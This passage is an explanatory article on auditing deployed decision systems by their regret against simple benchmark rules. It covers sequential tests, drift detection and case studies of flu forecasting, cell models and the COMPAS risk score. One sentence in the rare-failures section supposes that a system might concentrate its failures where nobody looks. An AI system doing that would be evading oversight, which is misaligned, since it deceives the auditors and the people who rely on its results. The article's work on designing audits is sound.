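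Requiring proof of compliance is hard on small operators, because a firm whose system makes 2,000 decisions a year can't demonstrate a regret below 1 or 2 points, however good the system is. It seems reasonable to require proof where mistakes are dangerous, and elsewhere to respond to an inconclusive audit by ordering more exploration and a longer log.

An operator that fails for lack of evidence will probably try again. If each audit has a 5 percent chance of passing an unacceptable system, 14 independent attempts give it a better than even chance of passing at least once. deVadoss compares ways to prevent this. One method halves the permitted chance of error at each attempt, starting at 2.5 percent, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent. But if audits have a fixed length, a good system's chance of passing also shrinks with each attempt, and eventually even a perfect record is not enough.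 Another method, alpha-investing, restores some of the operator's error allowance each time it earns a certificate. This roughly limits the share of certificates that go to unacceptable systems, but not the chance that such a system ever gets one. deVadoss tested these methods only on synthetic data.

### Testing while the system runs

So far the auditor has fixed the number of decisions in advance. In practice, people watch results come in and want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but repeatedly checking an ordinary test raises its false-alarm rate. If a two-sided test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate when applied once, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent when the auditor applies it at five equally spaced points and about 19 percent at ten, and it approaches 100 percent as the checks continue indefinitely.

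A betting-style test allows constant checking. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and, in every case, stakes a tenth of what she has on the benchmark. If only the benchmark is right, her money grows by 10 percent. If only the system is right, it shrinks by 10 percent, and otherwise it stays the same. With $d_t$ as the score of 1, −1 or 0 from before,

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,(1 + 0.1\, d_t).$$

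If the benchmark is no better than the system, these bets make no money on average, and a theorem of Jean Ville implies that the chance of $W_t$ *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check $W_t$ after every case and raise the alarm at 20, while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent. Statisticians call $W_t$ an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the benchmark is no better than the system.

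In the example with a 2-point lead, the logarithm of the auditor's money grows on average by

$$0.11 \ln 1.1 + 0.09 \ln 0.9 \approx 0.0010$$

per case. Reaching 20 requires growth of $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, which takes about 3,000 decisions on average. That looks slightly better than the fixed design's 3,100, but the time varies a lot. Half of all audits reach the alarm within about 2,300 decisions, while one in five takes more than 4,300. So an auditor who wants the same 80 percent chance of success must be ready to collect about 40 percent more data. In return, she finishes much sooner if the gap is larger than expected. A 4-point lead takes about 1,000 decisions on average.

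The number of decisions an audit needs depends on the size of the bet. When results differ in 20 percent of cases and the benchmark has a 2-point lead, the best stake is a tenth of the current money. With half that stake, the audit takes about 4,000 decisions. With double that stake, losses slightly outweigh gains in the long run, so the money stops growing even though the benchmark is better. Since the auditor doesn't know the lead in advance, practical versions of the audit adjust the stake as results arrive.

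Ville's theorem applies to the simple bet if the benchmark has no expected advantage at *any* decision, so an alarm shows only that the benchmark had an advantage at some point, not that it was better on average. The two claims are equivalent if the gap is constant. But if the benchmark did better for the first 3,000 cases and worse for the next 10,000, the auditor could get an alarm early and still find no regret over the whole log.

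Choe and Ramdas designed their method for this problem. It tests whether one forecaster has been better than another on average so far, which is the comparison needed to measure regret. For scores with fixed upper and lower limits, the method makes no assumptions about how conditions change. It produces a *confidence sequence*, a range for the average difference that the auditor can update after every case. With 95 percent probability, the range contains the true value at every moment.

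One study compared two sets of win probabilities for 25,165 American baseball games between 2010 and 2019, one from the website FiveThirtyEight and the other from Las Vegas betting odds. The betting odds were more accurate, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons. Good forecasters differ little in accuracy, so an operator who compares a strong system with a strong benchmark should expect a similar wait.

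Betting also works with many benchmarks. The auditor divides her 1 unit among 1,000 rules and raises the alarm when the total reaches 20. If one rule has a 2-point lead and the others contribute nothing, its share has to grow 20,000-fold, which takes about 9,900 decisions on average. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) uses e-values in a related way to keep a running list of the forecasters that could still be among the best, and applies the method to forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts.

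### Stopping early with partial feedback

In *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, Molitor (2026) compares a list of policies under continuous checking and partial feedback. He computes a confidence sequence for each policy's average payoff, dividing the permitted error equally among the policies, and eliminates a policy when the top of its range falls below the bottom of another's. An auditor can add the deployed system to the list, and if it is eliminated, some benchmark has beaten it. Molitor's first simulation included the policy that produced the data, and within 5,000 observations only the best of the six candidates was left.

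The required number of decisions grows with the logarithm of the number of policies and with the inverse square of the gap between the best two, much as in the formula based on Hoeffding's inequality. Molitor compared the method with studies whose size was fixed in advance to suit a particular gap. Because it can stop early, the method needed about 20 percent fewer observations on average when the true gap was 25 percent larger than planned, and 60 to 80 percent fewer when the gap was two to three times as large as planned.

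Molitor also reanalysed an experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria that compared seven ways of reducing the spread of misinformation with doing nothing. The analysis ruled out two of the eight options after about 1,000 users, but it took about 13,000 to rule out doing nothing, and three options remained at the end. An auditor can likewise expect to identify bad policies quickly, but may need more data than is available to separate the good ones.

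The confidence sequences come from *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022), by Waudby-Smith, Wu, Ramdas and colleagues. They let an audit stop at any time, but it then needs more decisions to reach the same margin of error. Suppose the system takes the benchmark's action 1 percent of the time and the action succeeds in 70 percent of cases. With 250,000 decisions, an ordinary one-sided margin of error is about 0.027. The formula that Molitor uses gives about 0.074 without an outcome model, and reducing that to 0.027 would take more than seven times as many decisions. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), by Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, builds confidence sequences from bets. In its experiments, these were not much wider than ordinary intervals, but the paper has no theory to predict their width.

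None of these methods can assess a benchmark whose actions the system never takes. Molitor's method also assumes that each policy's average payoff stays constant, which becomes less believable the longer the audit runs.

### Rare and severe failures

An audit can measure average regret accurately and still miss a system's worst mistakes. Suppose an ordinary mistake has a regret of 1, and once in 10,000 decisions the system makes a mistake with a regret of 100. These rare mistakes add 0.01 to average regret, and there is a 73 percent chance that a log of 3,100 decisions contains none of them.

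*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the same problem for guarantees about training. A limit on average regret still allows individual errors, and in some settings one error could cause large-scale harm. The agenda lists as an open question whether an algorithm can keep its regret low when some actions are irreversible.

An auditor can count severe failures separately, but ruling them out takes many cases. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean cases in a row is $(1 - p)^n$. To exclude a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, this chance has to be at most 5 percent when $p$ is 0.0001:

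$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000.$$

A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases, and two raise it to about 63,000. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, still has about a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 cases. Halving the permitted error at each new attempt means that each attempt needs about 6,900 more clean cases than the last.

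The calculation also assumes that someone checks every case and recognises every failure. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the auditor needs 60,000 cases in which they find none, instead of 30,000. Another assumption is that failures are accidental and equally likely anywhere in the log, which may be wrong if a system concentrates them where nobody looks.

A low overall failure rate also doesn't rule out a high failure rate within a small group. deVadoss points out that to give a guarantee for a group that makes up 1 percent of cases, a general audit must be 100 times as large as an audit of that group alone. To exclude a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 within such a group, the auditor would need about 3 million cases from the whole population, unless she sampled more heavily from the group. A system that handles 1,000 cases a day would take more than eight years to produce them,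 and both the system and its users would probably change in that time.

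## Auditing when conditions change

A long log covers months or years, during which the cases, the outcomes and the system may change. An auditor who uses one benchmark for the whole log can miss a shortfall because of this *drift*. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and conditions change halfway, but the system is right 70 percent of the time both before and after the change.

| | First 5,000 cases | Last 5,000 cases | Whole log |
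|---|---|---|---|
| System | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Rule A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Rule B | 50% | 80% | 65% |

External regret is −0.05, so the system passes. Yet in each half of the log, a simple rule was 10 points better.

A learning algorithm designed to minimise external regret may do even worse than this system. Hazan and Seshadhri (2009), in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, point out that such algorithms tend to settle on the best fixed choice, which is a poor strategy when conditions change. Here, an algorithm that did so would score about 65 percent with zero regret.

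### Regret in every time window

The auditor can look for such losses in every *window*, meaning every unbroken run of cases. For a window $I$ containing $|I|$ cases, regret is

$$R_I = \max_{b \in B} \; \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{t \in I} \big[\, u_t(b(x_t)) - u_t(a_t) \,\big].$$

In the example, it is 0.10 in each half.

Very short windows are useless because in a window of one case, some rule on the list is usually right, so almost any mistake by the system produces a regret of 1. Hazan and Seshadhri avoid this problem by looking for the window with the largest *total* loss, $|I| \times R_I$, which they call adaptive regret. Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, instead find the largest loss separately for each window length. They note that in many problems the best possible limit on adaptive regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, which is 100 for a log of 10,000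 cases. Such a limit doesn't help for windows of 100 cases or fewer, because a system can't lose more than 100 points in 100 cases.

Their own procedure has a limit on total regret that is smaller for shorter windows. It runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, each starting afresh and lasting for 1, 2, 4, 8 or more cases. By case 10,000, only about 14 copies are running. The procedure chooses among them at random, favouring those that have done well, so a copy that started after a change can take over from copies that learned under the old conditions. Later work, which *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) summarises, reduced the limit for a window of $\tau$ cases to the order of $\sqrt{\tau \log T}$. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.04 per decision for half of the example log, which suggests that a shortfall of 0.10 in both halves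 was avoidable.

This argument fails with partial feedback. Daniely and colleagues prove that no algorithm can give a comparable guarantee for every window if it observes only the payoff of its own action. A system must keep trying a neglected action to detect when it has become the best one, but trying it often enough to catch a brief improvement reduces the payoff too much the rest of the time. High regret in a short window may therefore have been unavoidable.

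*Online Learning* (2010) extends the idea to swaps by looking for the time window in which replacing some of the system's actions with others would have helped most. An auditor could use this to detect, for example, that a document system began misusing one folder in March.

### The cost of searching many windows

A log of 10,000 cases has about 50 million windows, so testing two rules in each takes 100 million comparisons. The correction for multiple comparisons is still manageable because it depends on the logarithm of that number. Hoeffding's inequality holds for independent cases even if a rule's true lead changes from one case to the next. For a window of 5,000 cases, the inequality gives a margin of error of 3.8 points if the auditor tests two rules in that window alone, and 9.3 points if she tests them in every window.

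The bigger problem is that short windows contain little evidence. For a 500-case window, the margin is 12 points if it is the only window planned and 29 points in a full search. As a compromise, the auditor can fix a few windows in advance. Four quarters of 2,500 cases each have a margin of 6.4 points, compared with 13 points for a window of that length in the full search. However, an operator who knows the windows' dates can prepare for them.

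### Benchmarks that switch

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, use a benchmark that can change rules a limited number of times. *Switching regret* is

$$R_k = \max_{b_1, \dots, b_T} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u_t(b_t(x_t)) - u_t(a_t) \,\big],$$

where the sequence $b_1, \dots, b_T$ may contain any rules from the benchmark class but may change rule at most $k$ times. In the example, "A for the first half, then B" needs one switch and scores 80 percent, so switching regret is 0.10.

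This comparison uses the whole log at once. There are exactly 20,000 ways to apply two rules to 10,000 cases with at most one switch, which gives a margin of error of 5.1 points. The 10-point gap is easier to establish this way than by searching all the windows. But each additional switch makes it easier for the benchmark to fit the log by chance. With ten switches, the margin is almost 13 points, and with no limit, the benchmark can use whichever rule was right in each case. The marketing audit's limit on budget changes restricted its benchmark in a similar way.

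Low regret in every window also limits switching regret, because a sequence of rules with $k$ switches divides into $k + 1$ windows, each with a single rule. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) uses this to turn a guarantee for every window into a guarantee on switching regret. For example, if no rule beats the system by more than 50 right answers in any window, no sequence with three switches can beat it by more than 200.

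### Limits on total change

Gradual drift may offer no clear moment to switch. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi deal with this in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) by comparing a learner with the best choice at every moment, while limiting how much conditions can change in total. If $\mu_t(b)$ is the expected payoff of rule $b$ in case $t$, one way to measure total change is

$$V = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{b \in B} \big|\, \mu_t(b) - \mu_{t-1}(b) \,\big|.$$

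In the example, both rules change by 30 points once, so $V$ is 0.3.

Even a good learner must lose more when conditions change more. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves this for a class of problems with partial feedback. Suppose conditions change every $H$ cases, by about $1/\sqrt{H}$ each time, which is too little to detect quickly. The learner loses about $\sqrt{H}$ points in each block of $H$ cases, or $T/\sqrt{H}$ over a log of $T$ cases. The total change is $V = T/H^{3/2}$, so $H = (T/V)^{2/3}$, and the average loss per decision is about $(V/T)^{1/3}$.

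For the example log, this is about 0.03, well below the 0.10 that the system lost. If the two rules had changed places a hundred times, $V$ would be 30 and the unavoidable loss could be as high as 0.14. These figures ignore constant factors and describe the worst case, so they are only a rough guide for setting a regret threshold, but they show that the threshold can't be zero against a moving benchmark. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) shows that in a related class of problems, an algorithm can achieve a loss of this order without knowing in advance how much conditions will change.

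### Switching without hindsight

An operator may object that nobody could have known at case 5,000 that rule A was about to fail. This is fair against "A for the first half, then B", because the auditor used hindsight to choose when to switch. She can answer it by adding benchmarks that adapt using only past data, as Daniely and colleagues require of all their benchmarks.

One such rule is "use whichever of A and B was right more often in the last 100 cases". After the change, it keeps using the wrong one for about 50 cases, so it gets about 15 fewer answers right. Over the whole log, it scores about 79.8 percent, almost 10 points more than the system. So in this example the operator only needed to notice the change soon afterwards, not know in advance when it would happen.

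Suppose instead that A and B swap accuracy rates every 100 cases. The best sequence in hindsight still scores 80 percent, but the adaptive rule follows the wrong rule half the time and scores 65 percent, less than the system's score. A version that looks back only 20 cases would score about 76 percent if the two rules make their mistakes independently. The auditor should therefore specify beforehand several versions that look back over different numbers of cases. If the better rule changed at random from one case to the next, looking back would not help, and the operator's objection would be correct.

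Learning algorithms can adapt in the same way. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) explains that an adaptive algorithm must keep regret low in every window without knowing which window it will be judged on. This needn't require much computing power, as Herbster and Warmuth's algorithms store just one weight for each rule. But an adaptive algorithm needs to know how every rule would have done on recent cases, so it adapts more slowly if feedback is partial or late.

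### A changed world or a changed system

If regret rises, the operator will want to know whether the world changed or the system did. A firm that rents a language model, for example, may not know that the supplier has updated it. To detect this, the auditor can send the system the same set of cases every week. If the answers change by more than the system's usual randomness, the system has changed.

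An operator who kept the old version can also measure the effect of the update. Suppose accuracy fell from 80 percent last year to 70 percent this year, and the old version gets 77 percent of this year's cases right. Harder cases then account for 3 points of the fall, and the update accounts for 7. Running the new version on last year's cases may give a different split, because an update can help with some kinds of cases and hurt with others.

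If the operator kept neither the old version nor a fixed set of cases, a simple benchmark rule provides weaker evidence. The rule can't have changed, so if its accuracy fell as much as the system's, the cases probably became harder. If only the system's accuracy fell, the system may have been updated, but the world may also have changed in a way that affects only the system. For example, customers might have started writing in a language that the system handles badly, which wouldn't affect a rule based on the size of a claim.

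Statistical tests can detect a change in the inputs themselves. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, rank each new observation against a fixed sample from before deployment. Many other methods keep adding new observations to the sample, so after a change it fills up with the data the test should detect. A fixed sample avoids this but makes successive ranks dependent. For instance, nine old values leave ten gaps into which a new value can fall, each with a probability of 1/10. If the first new value falls into the top gap, that gap is probably wide, and the probability that the next one falls there too rises to 2/11. Kuang and Xia calculate such probabilities exactly and bet against them, which lets an auditor check for changes continuously. They also prove that the size of the original sample limits how reliably any test of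 this kind can detect a change.

### Alarms for harmful drift

Many changes in a system's inputs are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore designed a test that raises an alarm only if the system's error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. They use data from before deployment to calculate an upper limit on the original error rate. As true outcomes arrive, they update a lower limit on the average error rate since deployment. The test raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even if someone checks after every case and conditions keep changing.

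In one experiment, a small neural network was trained on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested on distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Moving the digits within the image was the only distortion that consistently did enough harm to raise the alarm, although a person would find it the easiest to ignore. Another experiment added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful.

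An error alarm also goes off when cases become harder for every policy. To detect avoidable losses, an auditor can apply the same method to the difference between the benchmark's payoff and the system's. If the system and the benchmark both become 10 points less accurate, this difference stays the same and no alarm goes off.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also average over the whole period since deployment, so a good start can hide a later decline. Suppose a system has an error rate of 10 percent for 10,000 cases and 30 percent after that. With a tolerance of 5 points, its average error rate exceeds the 15 percent limit only after about 3,300 more cases, even if the auditor knows every outcome exactly. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a betting test of whether the expected error rate exceeded a limit at any point. This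 suits an operator who wants to stop losses early, but an alarm doesn't prove a shortfall over the whole log.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) address a further problem, the shortage of true outcomes, in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They use another model to label most cases and a few true labels to correct its bias, as in the method for correcting model grades described earlier. At each step, their monitor received one case with a true label and 15 without. In most experiments, they accepted a false-alarm risk of up to 25 percent, which is high for an audit.

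| Test | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| A small language model given harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The extra labels shortened the delay by about 20 percent for images and 12 percent for the language model. Better labelling models helped more. On the language task, the alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the image test.

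*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that for one such detector, the expected delay also shrinks as the rise in error grows. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for data in tables, proposes an alarm that requires separate evidence of a shift in the data and of harm. According to the paper, this method can't put an absolute limit on false alarms after a shift, because the new cases are no longer comparable with the old ones.

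### Outcomes that arrive late

All these alarms are delayed when outcomes take a long time to observe. Suppose a lender grants 1,000 one-year loans a month and its system deteriorates in January. By the time the first January loans reach full term, the lender will have granted about 12,000 more. It may also have replaced the system, so the audit would cover a version no longer in use.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can handle outcomes that arrive late and in batches, but the auditor still has to wait for them. In the meantime, the auditor can look at early signs, such as missed payments in the first three months, and compare this January's loans with last January's at the same age. But the link between early signs and final outcomes can also change. If 10 percent of borrowers miss an early payment and half of those used to default, the auditor will predict that 5 percent of all borrowers default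 after missing one. If a new payment scheme means that only a fifth of them now default, the true figure is 2 percent. Correcting the prediction with true outcomes doesn't help if those outcomes all date from before the scheme.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) considers how to use such early signs to monitor risk decisions. It notes that tests for harmful drift suit this purpose because harmless changes shouldn't trigger costly action. It adds that nobody had yet used these tests to assess evidence for governance.

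Late outcomes also restrict what counts as a fair benchmark. A lender can't follow "whichever rule was right more often in the last 100 cases" if those outcomes are still unknown. The benchmark has to use the last 100 cases with known outcomes, which may be a year old.

### Competitors that react

So far, the benchmark has faced the same conditions as the system. But if the operator had used the benchmark, competitors or customers might have behaved differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari defined *policy regret* to take this into account. Let the payoff in case $t$ depend on all the actions up to that point. Policy regret against the best constant action is then

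$$R_{\text{pol}} = \max_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u_t(b, \dots, b) - u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t) \,\big].$$

External regret would replace the first term with $u_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, b)$, which changes the current action but not the history.

The difference can reverse an audit's result. In the pricing example, the colluding first seller earns 0.171 per buyer and has an external regret of 0.006, which assumes its rival's price stays the same. But if the first seller charged 0.52 and the rival responded by lowering its price to about 0.55, the first seller would earn about 0.160. Its policy regret against charging 0.52 is therefore about −0.011, so it seems to have made the right choice.

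For this reason, Hartline and colleagues reject policy regret as a standard for pricing. Sellers that minimise it can reach outcomes called *policy equilibria*. These include every correlated equilibrium, as well as outcomes in which sellers don't respond most profitably to their rivals' current prices. Hartline and colleagues count the additional outcomes as collusion. They also cite a "folk theorem" from game theory, which implies that when sellers meet often enough, the threat of punishment can sustain approximately any stable collusive outcome. A test that allowed for such threats would therefore rule out little collusion.

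The paper also quotes a counterargument from American case law. In a 1988 decision, Judge Breyer asked how a court could make a firm ignore its competitors' probable responses when setting a price. Firms do expect reactions, and would make worse decisions if they ignored them. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. An operator who wants to know whether another policy would have earned more needs policy regret, while a regulator who wants to protect buyers needs a measure that excludes retaliation.

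Policy regret is also much harder to measure, because random price changes in single rounds don't show how a rival would respond to a lasting change. The operator would have to use the benchmark long enough for rivals to respond. If rivals take a week to adjust, the operator could alternate between the system and the benchmark in randomly chosen months and ignore data from the first week of each month.

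### Predictions that change their own outcomes

People also react to predictions, so using a prediction rule can change the cases or outcomes it is meant to predict. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) describes this as *performative prediction*. Each rule $h$ produces its own distribution of cases and outcomes, $\mathcal{D}(h)$. The auditor should judge $h$ by its average loss under $\mathcal{D}(h)$, but a log contains data only from $\mathcal{D}(\text{system})$.

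One example is a warning system that predicts which students will drop out. Suppose it flags 100 students, of whom 60 would have dropped out without help. The school helps all 100, and only 20 drop out. The system's predictions now appear wrong for 80 students, while the rule "everyone will graduate" is right for those 80. An accuracy audit would find a regret of 0.6 on these cases, because the rule's accuracy is 0.8 and the system's is 0.2. But if the school had used that rule, it would have helped nobody, and 60 students would have dropped out.

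The auditor can avoid this mistake by using graduation instead of accuracy as the payoff, and by comparing students who received help with similar students who did not. Kim and Perdomo study decisions that affect only the outcome of the person concerned, not who appears in the data or what their records contain. They show that in this case, data from randomly assigned decisions are enough to learn good decision rules. The weighting methods described earlier also remain valid, because the missing outcome is what would have happened to the same student after a different decision.

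These methods fail when people respond to the policy as a whole, because randomising individual decisions doesn't reveal that response. Suppose an insurer pays a random 1 percent of suspicious claims without investigation. Few customers will notice, so the insurer can learn from the log how "pay every claim immediately" would perform on the claims it receives now. If the insurer announced that policy, it would attract more false claims. Similarly, an applicant who learns which facts a lender's rule favours may change those facts.

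A successful system can cause the same problem without any announcement. Timans and colleagues cite the argument that an effective model should change the world it operates in. If a fraud detector has scared off people who make large false claims, the remaining large claims are mostly honest. Investigating every claim above $10,000 will then look wasteful, and investigating none will look better than it is. To find out how either rule would perform, the insurer would have to use it openly in randomly chosen regions for long enough that customers there adjust.

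## What comparisons with simple rules have found

Researchers have compared simple rules with systems that forecast flu, predict reoffending, warn of sepsis and model living cells. Some of these systems performed worse than the rule, some matched it and some did better. A system that performs worse has positive regret, and its users would have got better results from the rule. A system that matches the rule has zero regret, so it can be faulted only for costing more or being harder to check.

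### A flu forecaster that lost to last week's figure

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate flu levels in the United States, measured as the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes that share every Friday for the week before. Google had its search data immediately, so it could give an estimate almost a week sooner.

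Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) recount the history of Google Flu Trends in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*. The first version combined 45 variables that Google's engineers had picked from 50 million search queries. In its first test, on data from 2007 and 2008, its estimates of flu incidence had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. A high correlation does not show that estimates are accurate, because estimates that were always exactly double the true figure would have a correlation of 1. The system missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. A later version with about 160 variables gave estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

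Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a simple rule, which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu-like illness will equal the last share reported. Meteorologists call this a persistence forecast. From March 2007 to August 2015, about 440 weeks, the rule missed by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google by 0.38, which gives Google a skill score of −0.9. The rule was also closer than Google in most weeks in each of the ten regions that the CDC reports on. Another simple rule, which predicts the same share as in the same week last year, did worse than Google. It missed by 0.73 points on average, because one flu year can be very different from the next.

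The comparison has a problem that *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) had already pointed out in earlier comparisons. Some doctors report late, so the CDC revises each week's figure for at least two or three weeks. Anyone using the rule at the time would have had only the provisional figure, but most researchers had tested it with the final one. Using the final figure breaks the condition that a benchmark may use only information available when the decision was made.

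Katsikopoulos and colleagues therefore repeated their test with the provisional figures, for the weeks that have them. The rule's average error rose to 0.27 points and Google's to 0.42. Google's estimates were the same as before, so some of the increase must come from the weeks that dropped out or from the figures that counted as true. The rule was still more accurate, though its lead shrank from 0.18 points to 0.15.

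Kandula and Shaman measured the squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. It averaged 5.8 across the country and its regions in 2012–13, and was between 0.27 and 0.55 in the five other seasons they studied. If each season counts equally, 2012–13 accounts for about three-quarters of the total, so an audit that used squared error as the payoff would mostly measure performance in that one flu season.

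The search data were still useful. Kandula and Shaman combined Google's estimates with the CDC's figures for recent weeks in a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and refitted it every week using only past data. This cut the squared error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's provisional figures, which come out six days later. Google could therefore have avoided losing to the simple rule without abandoning the search data, by also using last week's CDC figure. It closed the service in 2015 without giving a reason.

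### Cell models that lost to addition

Biologists have trained foundation models (large neural networks that others can adapt to many tasks) on measurements of millions of single cells. They hope these models can predict what a cell will do when an experimenter turns some of its genes up or down, which would save a great deal of laboratory work. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five such models and two other deep-learning models.

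Their first test used data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the activity of 1,000 genes for each of the 62 remaining pairs. The benchmark adds the separate effects of the two genes, so it needs no data on pairs. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the benchmark across five random divisions of the pairs.

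Addition is hard to beat here because it is nearly always about right. Of the 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, only 5,035 (4 percent) differed from the additive prediction by more than noise would explain. None of the seven models found these exceptions better than a rule that predicts no change from an untreated cell. Finding them could have justified using a model over addition, which by definition can't find them.

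In a second test, the models predicted the effects of altering single genes that had not been altered in their training data. One benchmark was the average result of all the experiments in the training data, and another was a small linear model. No deep-learning model consistently beat either benchmark, but the models roughly matched them here, after doing worse than the benchmarks on pairs of genes. A linear model first trained on another experiment of the same sort consistently beat all the other methods. In two of the three tests, that other experiment used a different type of cell. Training on data from a similar experiment apparently helped more than using a large network.

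To avoid handicapping the models, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers to check their code. When one team sent a correction that made its model worse, the researchers reported the better, uncorrected result. They also looked at how the developers of three models had tested their own work and found that some of the benchmarks may have been unusually easy to beat, which an auditor should expect when the operator picks the benchmarks. In one case, the linear benchmark seems to have been set up so that it predicted no change for any gene it hadn't been trained on.

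Later work suggests that this result was not a fluke of their four datasets, which all came from cancer cells. *Systema* (2025) covered ten datasets and found that simple averages did about as well as three established models. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, describe another simple method that did better than the leading networks. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported a similar result on a related task, predicting how an unfamiliar group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

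But *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites newer benchmarks that score the predictions differently and find measures on which foundation models do better. It leaves the question open and advises choosing the measure to fit the intended use. A researcher looking for the few genes with a surprising response, for example, has little use for the average error over 1,000 genes. Researchers have to choose the measure before they see the results, though, as auditors do with the payoff.

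### Two facts against a commercial risk score

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared it with much simpler methods. They had records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which showed whether each had reoffended within two years. COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

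Dressel and Farid contrasted these two facts with the 137 that COMPAS collects. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company replied that the risk score uses only six of them. If that is right, the contrast is less striking, but the two-fact formula still predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Courts that switched to it would have had a rule that a defendant could check by hand.

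Two scores can also be equally accurate but differ in how well they estimate risk. Suppose both label the same 100 defendants as likely to reoffend, and 55 of them do. If one score put their risk at 55 percent and the other at 95 percent, the two would be equally accurate, but a judge who relied on the second would greatly overestimate the risk. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, raised this objection to another part of Dressel and Farid's study, in which people recruited online predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS.

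Bansak treated the share of people who expected a defendant to reoffend as a probability. These probabilities were too extreme. Two statistical models that used seven facts about each defendant gave probabilities much closer to the real rates, and the more complex model was only slightly better than an ordinary regression. Bansak compared people with formulas, so his results don't show whether COMPAS gives better probabilities than the two-fact rule.

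Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 645 people in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. On the original task, people who were told after each answer whether they were right were 64 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS and 68 percent for a regression. The regression's lead over COMPAS was measured on 1,000 defendants. If the two disagreed on a quarter of them, the lead has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it is only weak evidence that the regression is more accurate.

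They then tried a harder and more realistic task, predicting arrests for violent crime. Of the defendants, 11 percent were arrested for one. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time. People were right 83 percent of the time when they got feedback on their predictions and only 60 percent when they didn't, mainly because they predicted violence far too often. COMPAS clearly beat this human benchmark, although the humans weren't judges.

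However, the rule "nobody will be arrested for violence" is also right 89 percent of the time, so COMPAS beat the people but only tied with this constant rule. The problem is using accuracy as the payoff. When hardly anybody has a risk above 50 percent, "no" is the best guess for almost everyone, and a good score can't show that COMPAS ranks people correctly by risk.

Lin and colleagues compared risk rankings of 1,954 people in another state, 9 percent of whom later returned to prison. The rankings came from a different risk score, the LSI-R, from human participants given 15 facts about each person, and from a regression that used the same facts. A random half of the group would contain about half of those who returned. The half that the participants ranked riskiest contained 58 percent of them, compared with 74 percent for the LSI-R and 80 percent for the regression. The LSI-R did far better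 than the participants, who had never met the defendants, but not as well as an ordinary regression fitted to similar cases. An operator with past records could also have fitted such a regression.

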